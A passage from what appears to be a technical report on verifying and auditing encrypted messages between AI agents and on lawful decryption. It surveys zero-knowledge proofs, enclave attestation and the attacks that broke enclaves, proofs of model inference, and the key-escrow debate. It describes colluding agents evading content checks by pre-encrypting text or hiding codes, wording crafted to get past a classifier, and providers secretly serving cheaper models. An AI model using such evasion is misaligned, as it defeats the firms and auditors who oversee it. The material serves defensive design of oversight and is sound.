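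The software downloads the policy when it joins the network. It sends a proof with each encrypted message that the policy covers. The proof shows that the ciphertext decrypts to some text, that a certain part of this text is, for example, the domain name, and that this part satisfies the policy. The middlebox forwards the message only if the proof is valid.

Decryption is the difficult step because TLS doesn't use committing encryption, so a user could present a false key that makes a forbidden message appear to follow the rules. But Grubbs and colleagues noticed that the handshake that set up the connection, which the middlebox has also seen, allows only one possible key. The user therefore has to prove that the key came from that handshake. Recomputing the handshake inside the proof took 94 seconds. A shortcut that uses a hash already in the server's messages took 16.5 seconds, and later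 messages on the same connection can reuse the result.

They tested three kinds of policy. Two of them concern DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

| Policy | Time to make one proof |
|---|---|
| The connection carries web traffic and nothing else | 21 seconds, including the check of the handshake |
| An encrypted DNS query doesn't ask for any of 2 million blocked domains | 3.1 or 6.8 seconds, depending on the protocol |
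| A DNS query relayed through a proxy goes to an approved filtering service | 6.4 seconds |

Each proof is 128 bytes long, and the middlebox can check it in under five milliseconds whatever the policy. The user's side does nearly all the computation and also has to store up to 208 MB of parameters for the proof system. Whoever generates these parameters could keep a secret that lets them forge proofs, so the middlebox's operator, or somebody the operator trusts, should generate them.

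In *Zombie* (2024), Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues cut the delay for a DNS query to about 250 milliseconds. A stream cipher's keystream doesn't depend on the message, so the user's computer can generate it and prove it correct while idle. Only the rest of the proof has to wait for the message. Part of the apparent gain came from better hardware, since they estimate that the 2022 design would have taken about 1.2 seconds on the same machines. The proofs grew to 30 KB, but nobody has to be trusted to generate parameters. The middlebox can also forward messages first and check the proofs afterwards, which removes the delay but lets a forbidden message out. Checking afterwards is no drawback for an auditor who arrives a year later.

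Zhang and colleagues also tested rules that a firm might well want for its agents, using five of Microsoft's patterns for spotting sensitive data, such as US bank account, passport and social security numbers. Proving that a 100-byte message contained none of these took 0.2 seconds. For a 2,000-byte message, it took 6.4 seconds and about 10 GB of memory. The method would therefore be manageable for the pump agents' short offers but not for a long contract.

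Two colluding agents can still evade the check by encrypting their forbidden text before they put it into the message. The proof will then correctly show that the resulting ciphertext contains no passport number. Grubbs and colleagues accept this limitation and say they don't want to block all circumvention, because that would turn filtering into censorship.

Proofs can also cover decisions and logs. *Prezta* (Wei, 2026) describes a compiler that turns access rules into proofs that an authorization decision followed them. It passes 83 per cent of the conformance tests for XACML, a standard language for such rules. Generating a proof takes tens of seconds on a desktop computer, and checking it takes tens of milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a network operator to prove that figures about its traffic are correct without handing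 over the logs it computed them from. The results are preliminary.

### Proving what a website sent

Suppose the seller wants to know that the buyer has at least $420,000 in the bank, and the buyer doesn't want to show its balance. The bank's website displays the balance over TLS, but the buyer and the bank both hold the authentication keys, so the buyer could have forged the page.

DECO and TLSNotary solve this by bringing a third party, often called a notary, into the connection. The buyer's software and the notary each hold a share of the session's secrets. They act as a single TLS client by means of multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In outline:

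1. The buyer and the notary connect to the bank together. The bank sees one ordinary client.
2. The bank sends the encrypted page, and the buyer commits to what it received.
3. The notary releases its share of the secrets. Before this, the buyer couldn't have forged a message from the bank, and now it is too late to replace the page.
4. The buyer opens part of the page, or proves in zero knowledge that the balance on it is at least $420,000.

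Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* that the website doesn't have to cooperate or even give permission. That is a large advantage over signed receipts. The weak point is the notary. If it colludes with the buyer, the two hold all the secrets and can forge any page. The seller can avoid this risk by acting as the notary, but then the seller has to be online during the session.

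*Binding Agent ID* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents. To prove that a response from an outside service, such as a model provider, contained certain data, the agent would record the session and use the session's keys as secret inputs to the proof. But an agent that held the complete keys from the start could have forged the response, so a recording isn't enough without something like a notary. No such proof shows that what the service sent was true.

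### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to look into. It can run an ordinary program at nearly full speed, so a firm doesn't have to translate its rule into the arithmetic of a proof system. The firms have to know which program is running, though, and attestation is meant to tell them. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain the usual procedure. For the pump sale it could look like this:

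1. The firms and the auditor agree on a program that applies the rule, and publish its source code. Anybody can build it and compute its measurement, which is a hash of the program.
2. The operator loads the program into an enclave. The hardware measures what it has loaded, and the program generates a key pair.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the program's public key. The agents check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compare the measurement with their own, and only then encrypt copies of their messages to that key.
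4. The program decrypts each message, applies the rule and releases a verdict. A new attestation ties the verdict to a hash of the message's ciphertext.

Jin and colleagues ran an AI agent this way in Amazon's cloud, inside a program that checked its answers. The enclave made the steps 25 to 38 per cent slower. An attestation took about 0.1 seconds to produce and five milliseconds to check. The computer cost 19 cents an hour to rent, 18 times as much as the smallest one that could have run the agent without an enclave. When they changed the checking program, the attestation or the agent's answer, verification failed every time, as it should.

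The best-known system built on published measurements is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple said in 2024 that it records the measurement of every software release for these servers in a public transparency log and publishes the software for inspection. A phone encrypts its request to the keys of particular servers only after they have attested that they are running software listed in the log. The servers are supposed to delete the request after answering it. Apple also gave researchers a virtual version of the server to test and offered up to $1 million for serious flaws.

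Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so relying on the attestation ultimately means trusting Apple's claims about its own machines. The log makes those claims public and the same for everyone. To run special software for one customer, Apple would have to publish the software's measurement where researchers could find it, or subvert its own hardware. Private Cloud Compute is meant to keep requests private, not to judge them, but the pump firms could use the same arrangement for a program that releases verdicts.

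A verdict from an enclave or a proof also reveals something about the message. An auditor who can ask whether the price was under $5,000, then under $2,500, and so on, can find any whole-dollar price up to $10,000 with 14 questions. The firms should therefore set the rules in advance and limit how many the auditor can add later.

### What physical attacks showed

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The cheapest device cost about $50, and the others less than $1,000. Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory, but the attacked designs always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory for long enough can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

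WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that genuine Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can sign a valid attestation for a program that isn't running in an enclave. The pump firms would then encrypt their messages to the attacker's key, and the auditor would accept any verdict the attacker issued.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access to the hardware, and pointed to the physical security of data centres. This matches their documentation, but it offers little reassurance to a firm that bought the technology because it doesn't trust the operator, who has physical access. Enclaves still protect against hackers who break in over the network and against curious administrators who don't open the machines. If the seller's firm ran the pump sale's enclave in its own building, the buyer would have good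 reason to object. A data centre that neither firm controls would be better. Apple's servers use different chips, and these three attacks did not target them.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the readable text | The party that makes the proof | The program in the enclave |
| What a true verdict depends on | The mathematics, the parameters and a correct translation of the rule | The manufacturer's keys, the chip and a program without exploitable bugs |
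| What an operator with a soldering iron can do | Spy on its own messages | Possibly read everyone's messages and forge verdicts |
| Typical cost for a short message | From a fraction of a second to some 20 seconds | A modest slowdown |

Zhang and colleagues concede that software for making zero-knowledge proofs can also leak secrets, for example through its timing. But that software runs on the computer of the secrets' owner, while an enclave usually holds one party's secrets on another party's machine, which makes spying much easier. A proof is therefore the better choice for a single number such as a price, though an enclave may be the only method fast enough for a long document or a complicated rule.

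### Rules that need judgement

Both methods require a rule that a computer can apply. A computer can check that a payment is under $10,000 or that the recipient is on an approved list, but it can't directly check that a message is not deceptive, because nobody knows how to write that as a formula. A firm can only substitute a classifier, a model trained to label messages. The proof or attestation then shows that a particular classifier labelled the message "not deceptive", which is much weaker evidence than a proof that the message isn't deceptive.

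Jin and colleagues measured the error rates of two automated checks. One used Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54 per cent of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the safe ones. Suppose a classifier with these error rates checked 100,000 messages between agents, of which 100 were unsafe. It would miss 46 of the unsafe messages and raise about 11,000 alarms, of which only about one in 200 would be right. If a human examiner read every flagged message, they would read thousands of innocent ones, and the system would lose much of its privacy. The other check, a fact-checking program, rejected 39 per cent of the correct statements.

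The attestation would be valid for each of these mistakes. It may make them more harmful, since people tend to take a cryptographic seal as a sign of approval. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the published classifier and search for wording that gets past it.

In their own test, the program in the enclave sent the text to Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the attestation covered that program but not the model that classified the text. The text also left the enclave. That was acceptable for them because they weren't trying to keep it secret, but the pump firms would have to run the classifier inside the enclave.

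*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds the same limit in systems that attest which agent is running. Such a system "authenticates the container and not the content", and the paper lists checking an agent's intentions among the problems no current technology solves. A firm would do better to break a vague rule into exact ones. For example, it can't prove that its agent negotiated honestly, but it can prove that every payment went to an approved supplier, that every price was within the agreed range and that the contract's field for other fees was zero.

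### Proofs of a large model's work

A firm that wants a classifier's result without trusting an enclave needs a proof of the neural network's whole computation. Such proofs have improved quickly. The 2024 system zkLLM could prove an answer from a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

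By November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) could prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs only 6.4 cents at public rental prices, so a firm could prove 10,000 such runs a day for $640. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

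The first difficulty is that Sable's proof doesn't cover the original model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded fractions, and the rounding varies with the hardware and the order of operations. A proof needs one exact answer, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers. The converted model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86 per cent of positions. On two standard tests, converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The provider also has to serve customers the converted model, since the proof doesn't apply to any other.

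Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge either. They reveal some values from inside the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a secret model. Each proof is also more than 100 MB. Solberg intends them for open models and for verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle proofs of that size.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. The proofs are about 19 MB per request and cover up to 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one output token, which would suit a classifier that answers with one word. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant to cover what commercial services do, including hidden prompts, tool calls and multi-turn conversations. It reports proofs of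 8 MB for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

Most of this work is designed to hide the model from its customers. To check a secret message, the proof has to hide the model's input and show that this input is the text inside a particular ciphertext or commitment. This is possible in principle, since zero-knowledge proofs can hide any input. But the firm would need a proof of decryption as well as a proof of the classifier's output, and that output may still be wrong.

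Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 16 to 131 seconds to prove the work it covers on 512 tokens, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

### Random checks on a model provider

If proofs take too much computation to produce for every answer, an auditor can demand them for a few. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check whether a provider runs the model it sells. Because the customer sees only the answer, a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model or less precise arithmetic, or earn more by billing for hidden reasoning that never took place.

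1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model.
2. For every request, it records the scores from which the model chose each token, and sends the customer a commitment to them along with the answer. It can delete the scores after a while if nobody asks for an audit.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, it reveals who it is and demands a proof.
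4. The provider runs the full-precision model again, forces it to choose the same tokens as before, and proves how far the two sets of scores differ.

The comparison allows for the small differences that honest hardware produces, so the provider doesn't have to convert its model to whole numbers. A cheaper model produces large differences far more often. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the scores differed by more than a set threshold at 0.017 per cent of tokens in honest use, 1.7 per cent with less precise arithmetic and 11 per cent with a smaller model.

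On a single request, the test caught the use of a smaller model between 42 and 99 per cent of the time, but the use of less precise arithmetic only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of the time. Even a low catch rate is enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on a tenth of all requests and the test catches 1 per cent of those, the formula for sampling a log gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit in 3,000 audits. Guo and colleagues would allow up to three hits a day as possible false alarms. Under that rule, the chance of exposing such a provider is at least 30 per cent on any one day, and exposure is nearly certain within a month. They estimate fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 honest requests, but they extrapolated that rate from tests of only a few thousand.

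Recording and committing to the scores reduced the provider's throughput by 1 per cent or less, but proving an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it.

Guo and colleagues say their method works without trusted hardware. The machines that answer customers don't need it, but the prototype makes its proofs in an Intel enclave of the type that TEE.fail broke, on a computer the provider would presumably own. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave in principle, but proving a 70-billion-parameter model at full precision goes well beyond what Sable has done. The published hash also shows only that the provider keeps using the same reference model, not that it is the advertised one.

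The method also assumes that a provider cheats to save money and therefore cheats often. As with sampling a log, 3,000 random audits would almost certainly miss a provider that altered one answer in a million, perhaps to favour a certain pump manufacturer.

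## Should an auditor be able to decrypt without the parties' help?

All the methods described so far need help from a participant in the conversation or from software that one of the parties controls. Message franking needs a recipient who reports, an audit copy needs an endpoint that saves the true text, and a zero-knowledge proof needs a firm willing to make it. If the seller offers a price of $800 in return for a consultant's fee, and both sides want to hide the arrangement, an outsider has only the relay's ciphertext.

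Exceptional access is a built-in way for a third party to decrypt without the sender's or recipient's help. Governments and cryptographers have argued about it since the early 1990s, mostly as it applies to telephone calls and messages between people.

### The case for access

Courts don't normally rely on a suspect to hand over the evidence. Police can search an office, a bank can produce its records, and a telephone company can connect a wiretap without telling the customer. With end-to-end encryption, the suspects may be the only people who can decrypt the messages. The UK makes it a crime to refuse a lawful order to produce a key, but the maximum sentence is two years in most cases, so a suspect who faces twenty years for what the messages contain is better off refusing. If the channel has forward secrecy, even a suspect who is willing to comply may no longer have the keys.

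*Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) makes an unusually specific case for access. Levy and Robinson, who were both technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, want access only to named targets, with legal authorisation and the service provider's help. They accept that it won't always be possible. In the UK, a minister and an independent judge must both approve the use of the most intrusive powers.

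They also object to the usual alternative, hacking the suspect's phone. Hacking requires a stock of software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, so the government has to leave everyone else's phones vulnerable. It also encourages a market where anybody with enough money can buy such flaws. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, adds that nothing about hacking ensures that the police use it lawfully. He would prefer an open mechanism with safeguards against abuse and undetectable mass surveillance. This argument is serious because a government refused exceptional access will probably keep hacking phones.

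### The case against it

Neumann (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, wrote the best-known reply with 14 other computer scientists and security experts. They don't object to lawful surveillance as such. Their objection is that nobody knows how to build access for the police without making everyone's communications less safe:

- A thief who steals the access key can read whatever the police could read. The key's holder becomes a target for every foreign intelligence service.
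- Systems would have to give up forward secrecy, because somebody must keep a way to decrypt messages after the parties have deleted their keys.
- Every app would need extra code, and this code would be hard to test because the police would use it in secret.
- Other countries would demand the same access. If a British developer's app has users in China, the developer would have to decide whether to obey the Chinese police too.

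The last objection is partly political, but it has a technical basis. A provider that can't decrypt anything can truthfully tell every government so. Once it has built a way to decrypt for one country's courts, it can refuse another country's only on legal or moral grounds, which is much harder if it has staff there.

*Talking in the Dark* describes the dispute as one between two ideas of security, as well as between security and privacy. It contrasts people who think stronger police powers protect the public best with people who think the public depends on intact encryption. The same message system may carry a kidnapper's demands and a hospital's records.

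Access may also fail in the case meant to justify it, when the parties are hiding something. Two conspirators can encrypt their text before they give it to the messaging app, or agree on a code, as they can with checks by zero-knowledge proof. Some criminals move to other services. Around 60,000 people used EncroChat, which sold specially encrypted phones, before French and Dutch police broke into it in 2020. But Levy and Robinson don't expect criminals simply to move elsewhere if they learn about the access. Some criminals are careless, or have to use the same app as their victims. Exceptional access would therefore catch some people who are hiding something, though probably fewer of the most determined ones.

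Earlier warnings about encryption also proved exaggerated. According to Neumann and colleagues, a unit of the FBI predicted in 1992 that at most 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible within three years. In 2010, US authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps, of which six encountered encryption and none failed because of it. But the large messaging apps did not yet encrypt everything by default, so these figures don't measure how much evidence the police lose today.

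### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed key escrow, in which a trusted party keeps a copy of the keys. The keys were to be in the Clipper chip, a piece of hardware for encrypting telephone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how a wiretap would have worked:

1. Before a call, each chip sent a 128-bit field with its serial number, the key for that call and a 16-bit checksum. It encrypted the call's key with a unit key built into the chip, and then encrypted the whole field with a key common to all chips.
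2. The police recorded the call and the field. With the common key, they read the serial number.
3. They took the number to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of the unit key. Adding the shares bit by bit without carrying gave the key, but either share alone revealed nothing about it.
4. With the unit key they recovered the key for the call, and with that the conversation.

The receiving chip refused to decrypt a call until it had a valid field. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that this check was too weak to stop a determined user from sending a field that the chip accepted but the police couldn't use. NIST (1994) answered that the government had known users could evade the feature, that doing so took substantial time and trouble, and that nobody had to buy the chip. This answer may have been adequate for ordinary callers, but the people the police most wanted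 to hear had the most reason to take the trouble.

Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a stronger check. The growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and buyers had little reason to pay for special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to sell a full product with the chip, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. By the end of the decade the government had given up key escrow and relaxed its export rules for encryption.

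Clipper never became large enough to test whether escrow agencies would lose their keys, but it does show how much escrow depends on forcing each sender to include a correct copy of the key. The newer designs below have the same difficulty.

### The hidden participant

Levy and Robinson reject a global key in government hands, which they call "catastrophically dumb". They suggest that the service provider silently add an investigator to a conversation. Wiretaps on early digital telephone exchanges worked similarly, through the conference-call function.

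A messaging provider usually runs the directory from which each phone gets the other users' public keys. In many group chats it also controls the list of members. The provider could add the investigator's key to the list, and each phone would encrypt its messages to that key as well. Phones normally announce a new member, so the provider would have to suppress the announcement. Nobody needs to break the encryption, and no government gets a key to other conversations. Levy and Robinson also want a human employee of the provider to carry out each request, which would limit the number of requests. The investigator would stay hidden, unlike an auditor whom the pump firms openly add to their group.

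Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied in *On ghost users and messaging backdoors* (2018) that even if the provider hides the announcement only on a suspect's phone, it has to put the code that hides it on everyone's phone. If it could send altered software to suspects alone, it wouldn't need the hidden participant. Green also pointed out that providers were already making it harder to add someone secretly. In Signal, an existing member has to authorise each new one, so the server can't add anyone by itself. In other systems, a public log of users' keys would expose a false entry. Governments would then have to accept losing this means of access or forbid providers to improve their security, and Green worried most that they would forbid it.

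Under Levy and Robinson's own principles, companies shouldn't knowingly remove access that helps the police unless customers get a real benefit. But customers do benefit when their provider can't secretly add somebody to a private conversation. Franklin and Thompson (2019) report in *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* that 47 organisations, companies and experts signed a letter against the proposal in May 2019. On WhatsApp, a hidden participant would now have to get past both the public key directory and the phone's own warning.

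### Scanning on the device

In client-side scanning, a phone checks text or pictures before encrypting them and reports certain matches. Providers already use perceptual hashes to search unencrypted uploads for known images of child abuse. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes or compresses an image, so a slightly altered copy can still match.

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for checking photos that users upload to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a database of disguised hashes and attach an encrypted result. Apple could examine the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Scheffler and Mayer report the fear that foreign governments would push for the database to include other kinds of content. Users can't easily check what it contains because the hashes are disguised. Researchers soon produced different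 images with the same Apple hash. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Software on the sender's phone that automatically tells an outsider about a message leaves the encryption intact but changes what it guarantees, because the outsider learns something the sender didn't choose to reveal. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021), in *Outside Looking In*, reviewed several ways to detect harmful content and concluded that user reports and metadata analysis were the most likely to preserve end-to-end encryption's guarantees. A filter that warns only its own user is much less intrusive, but it wouldn't help an auditor if that user is the one concealing the message.

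An auditor also can't use scanning to learn what two firms agreed in a negotiation unless someone knew beforehand what to look for. Scanning is far better at detecting known images than at detecting a new offer of a consultant's fee.

### Intruders in interception systems

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, by switching on the lawful-interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges. Neumann and colleagues also describe how Chinese hackers broke into Google's systems and reached its database of surveillance targets. The hackers could presumably learn which of their own agents the US authorities had noticed.

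The largest known case came to light in autumn 2024. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had broken into several American telecommunications companies. In November the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In December 2024, US officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging.

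This supports the warning that interception systems attract spies, but it doesn't prove that the wiretap systems let the hackers in, since investigators have also described stolen passwords and known router flaws. Hackers with that much control could have intercepted unencrypted calls even without CALEA. The Greek case is clearer evidence that intruders can use an interception feature themselves. Neither case involved a system like Ryan's or Green's, described below, in which each decryption should leave evidence.

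### The EU and the UK

Neither the EU nor the UK had settled the dispute by the end of 2025. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for child abuse material. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. On 26 November 2025, after several failed attempts, the member states' governments agreed on a version that would allow services to scan but not require it. They still had to negotiate the final text with Parliament.

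As the EU retreated from compulsory scanning, the Commission was looking for other ways to give the police lawful access to encrypted data. In June 2025 it promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, which was to assess ways of doing so without undermining security.

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a secret notice that requires it to maintain a capability to help with interception. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that such a notice had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users abroad. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption, Advanced Data Protection, from the UK. In August the US Director of National Intelligence said the UK had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported a new notice that covered only British users.

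A separate British law, the Online Safety Act 2023, lets the regulator Ofcom require services to use approved technology to find child abuse material in private messages. While the law was in Parliament, the government said Ofcom would use this power only where it was technically feasible.

Apple's case gives some support to the argument about jurisdiction. A British order apparently covered people outside Britain, and another government had to intervene on their behalf. British users ended up with weaker protection against hackers as well as against their own government.

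### Dividing a key among custodians

A key can be divided to avoid a single point of failure. Clipper split each key between two agencies, and an investigator needed both shares, so either agency could block a wiretap by losing its share. Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, can let any three of five custodians recover a key while any two learn nothing about it.

Suppose the auditor's secret decryption key is 7. A dealer hides it in the formula f(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x², modulo 11, where the 2 and the 5 are random. The five custodians receive f(1) to f(5), which are 3, 9, 3, 7 and 10. Three points determine a curve of this type, so custodians 1, 2 and 3 can compute the key:

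3 × 3 − 3 × 9 + 1 × 3 = −15, which is 7 modulo 11

Two custodians know only two points, and for every possible key, exactly one curve passes through both points. A real system uses a much larger number in place of 11.

The custodians can decrypt a single message without putting the key together or giving anyone the means to decrypt the others. If each message carries the value g^e from its sender, as in the auditor's encrypted copies, each custodian can raise g^e to the power of its own share. Someone else then combines the three results into (g^e)^7, which decrypts that message.

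If a thief compromises each custodian independently with probability 0.1, the chance of getting at least three shares is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

This is less than a tenth of the risk with one holder. The next table separately assumes that each custodian has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable when an auditor asks.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the auditor can't use it |
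|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

This calculation assumes that the custodians fail independently, but they may run the same software on the same cloud service, hire the same security firm or answer to the same government. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a common failure that exposes them all, the risk for three of five is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028, more than three times the risk with independent failures. Adding custodians with the same weakness would hardly help.

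XChat, X's encrypted messaging service, divides users' keys among three servers, but Matthew Green notes on the blog where he published *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* that X controlled all three. X could therefore probably recover a user's key, either on its own or under a court order. An engineering lead at X later told him that some of the servers used special hardware to protect the keys. That would help against outside attackers, but X would still control all three servers.

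A thief could also collect shares over several years. If the 0.1 is a yearly risk and stolen shares remain useful, each custodian has a 65 per cent chance of losing its share within ten years, and the thief has a 77 per cent chance of getting at least three. The custodians can reduce this risk by replacing their shares every year. They add a new random curve that passes through zero at x = 0, which changes every share but not the key, and then delete the old shares. A thief then needs three shares from the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 8 per cent.

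Neumann and colleagues doubt that police would tolerate such precautions, because police want access quickly and at any hour. An auditor examining the pump sale a year later can wait a week while custodians in several countries check the request, so threshold custody suits audits better than live surveillance. However, three custodians who collude can still decrypt a message without anyone else knowing.

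### Decryption that leaves a trace

Using a key normally leaves no trace. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) therefore proposes locking the key inside a hardware device that decrypts a message only after somebody has logged the request. Ryan compares this to a sealed envelope he left for his parents when he went out as a teenager. They could open it if he failed to come home, but he could tell if they had.

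The log is a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect. For the pump sale, it would work as follows:

1. The device remembers the last root of the log that it has seen.
2. The auditor adds a request to decrypt the $840 message. The log's operator computes a new root, with an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the old root.
3. The device checks both proofs. If they are valid, it decrypts the message and remembers the new root.
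4. The pump firms search the log for a hash of their ciphertext and find that somebody has asked to open it.

If a firm should learn only how often the auditor decrypts, the log can contain values that nobody can link to particular messages. This would suit a criminal investigation better, but it gives an innocent person no way to learn about their own case.

The log's operator could still give the device one history and the public another. To prevent this, the device signs its current root together with a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the date and that day's closing stock-market index. Users check that the signed root belongs to the log they see. If they can't get a signature from the device, they should assume somebody has broken the agreement.

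*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this type built with trusted hardware. Decryption was fast enough, taking about 5.5 milliseconds even with 300,000 log entries. The obstacle is having to trust the hardware, because a spy who extracted the key could read everything without adding an entry to the log. The 2025 attacks on enclaves show how an operator with physical access to the device might extract the key. Ryan suggests that an international group of companies with reputations to protect could make the device together. Dividing the key among several devices of different designs would also be sensible, so that breaking one design wouldn't expose it.

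*Key recovery* (2017) proposes requiring a large computation for each recovery, which would make it expensive as well as public. If recovering one key cost $10,000, a hundred keys would cost $1 million, but a billion would cost $10 trillion, making mass surveillance unaffordable. The scheme would also give rich countries more access than poor ones, and the price would fall as computers improved.

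### Accountable court orders

The public can't tell from a log of decryptions whether the court orders behind them were proper. US courts often seal surveillance orders and forbid the technology company from telling its customer. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to check such orders while they remain secret.

In a system designed by Frankle and colleagues, the judge publishes a commitment to the order, the investigator to the request sent to the company, and the company to its response. They can then prove in zero knowledge that these steps are consistent, for instance that the investigator requested no more than the judge allowed. The courts also use multi-party computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders, without revealing each judge's figures to the others. Frankle and colleagues found this efficient enough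 for the whole US federal court system.

The method can expose an investigator who goes beyond an order, but not one who uses a stolen key without ever asking for an order, because decryption doesn't depend on the published commitments. It could supplement a device like Ryan's, which forces decryptions to be logged but doesn't verify that a judge approved them.

### Warrants built into the encryption

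Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, try to make the encryption itself enforce these conditions. They start from three public rules that determine which warrants the system permits, what the public learns about a warrant, and which messages a warrant covers. For example, the rules might allow at most 1,000 targets a year and make public the length of each warrant but not the target's name.

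Their simpler system covers only messages sent after a warrant takes effect. Suppose a competition authority suspects the pump manufacturer of fixing prices:

1. A judge approves a warrant for the messages of the seller's agent.
2. The authority publishes the permitted facts about it in a public ledger, with a proof that it follows the rules. It also publishes the warrant itself in encrypted form.
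3. Before sending a message, each user's software downloads the latest entry and makes two ciphertexts. The recipient can open one of them as usual.
4. The other is for the authority. It combines the message with the encrypted warrant in such a way that the authority gets the text if the warrant covers the message, and nothing if it doesn't. The sender can't tell which.

No master key can open older messages, so a thief who steals the authority's secrets today can't read last year's negotiation. A thief or dishonest official could still abuse the system by activating a new warrant, but the public can see that someone has done so, and people can then change the keys.

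This doesn't help the auditor a year after the pump sale. Opening old messages would require a ciphertext that can be decrypted only with proof of a published warrant, even though the warrant didn't exist when the sender encrypted the message. This is called extractable witness encryption, and cryptographers have reason to think a fully general version can't exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system like theirs that could open old messages would imply at least a special version of it. They conclude that access to old messages may be inherently prone to abuse. Ryan's device avoids the problem only by keeping a powerful key in hardware that everyone has to trust.

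Both systems also need senders to produce the authority's ciphertext correctly. The recipient or the provider can reject a faulty ciphertext, but two users who cooperate can leave the system or encrypt their text before sending it. Green and colleagues say they aren't proposing their design for real use. It is useful because it shows that a government could plausibly promise accountable access to future messages but shouldn't promise the same for past ones.

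### Are agents' messages different?

When two people conspire, the suspects are the people using the channel, but an agent using a channel usually belongs to someone else. If the two pump agents arrange a kickback against their owners' interests, both firms will want to read the messages, and each can consent in advance to access to its own agent's keys. The main moral objection to exceptional access is that it overrules the person whose secrets are being read, so it doesn't apply here.

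An auditor with the session keys could also catch agents who defeat message franking by opening a harmless message in place of the one they exchanged. The auditor could decrypt the original ciphertext and read the real message, but only if the relay kept that ciphertext and the encryption is committing. The firm's software, not the agent's model, should create the keys and deposit them with the custodians. It should deposit only decryption keys, because anyone with the agent's signing key could make offers in the agent's name.

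An agent is also easier to confine than a person because its owner can block other apps and network connections, while a person can buy another phone. But agents can still hide a code in their text or find an unauthorised channel, as those in OpenAI's security tests did. Access to the official channel is still useful, but a clean result doesn't prove that the agents didn't collude.

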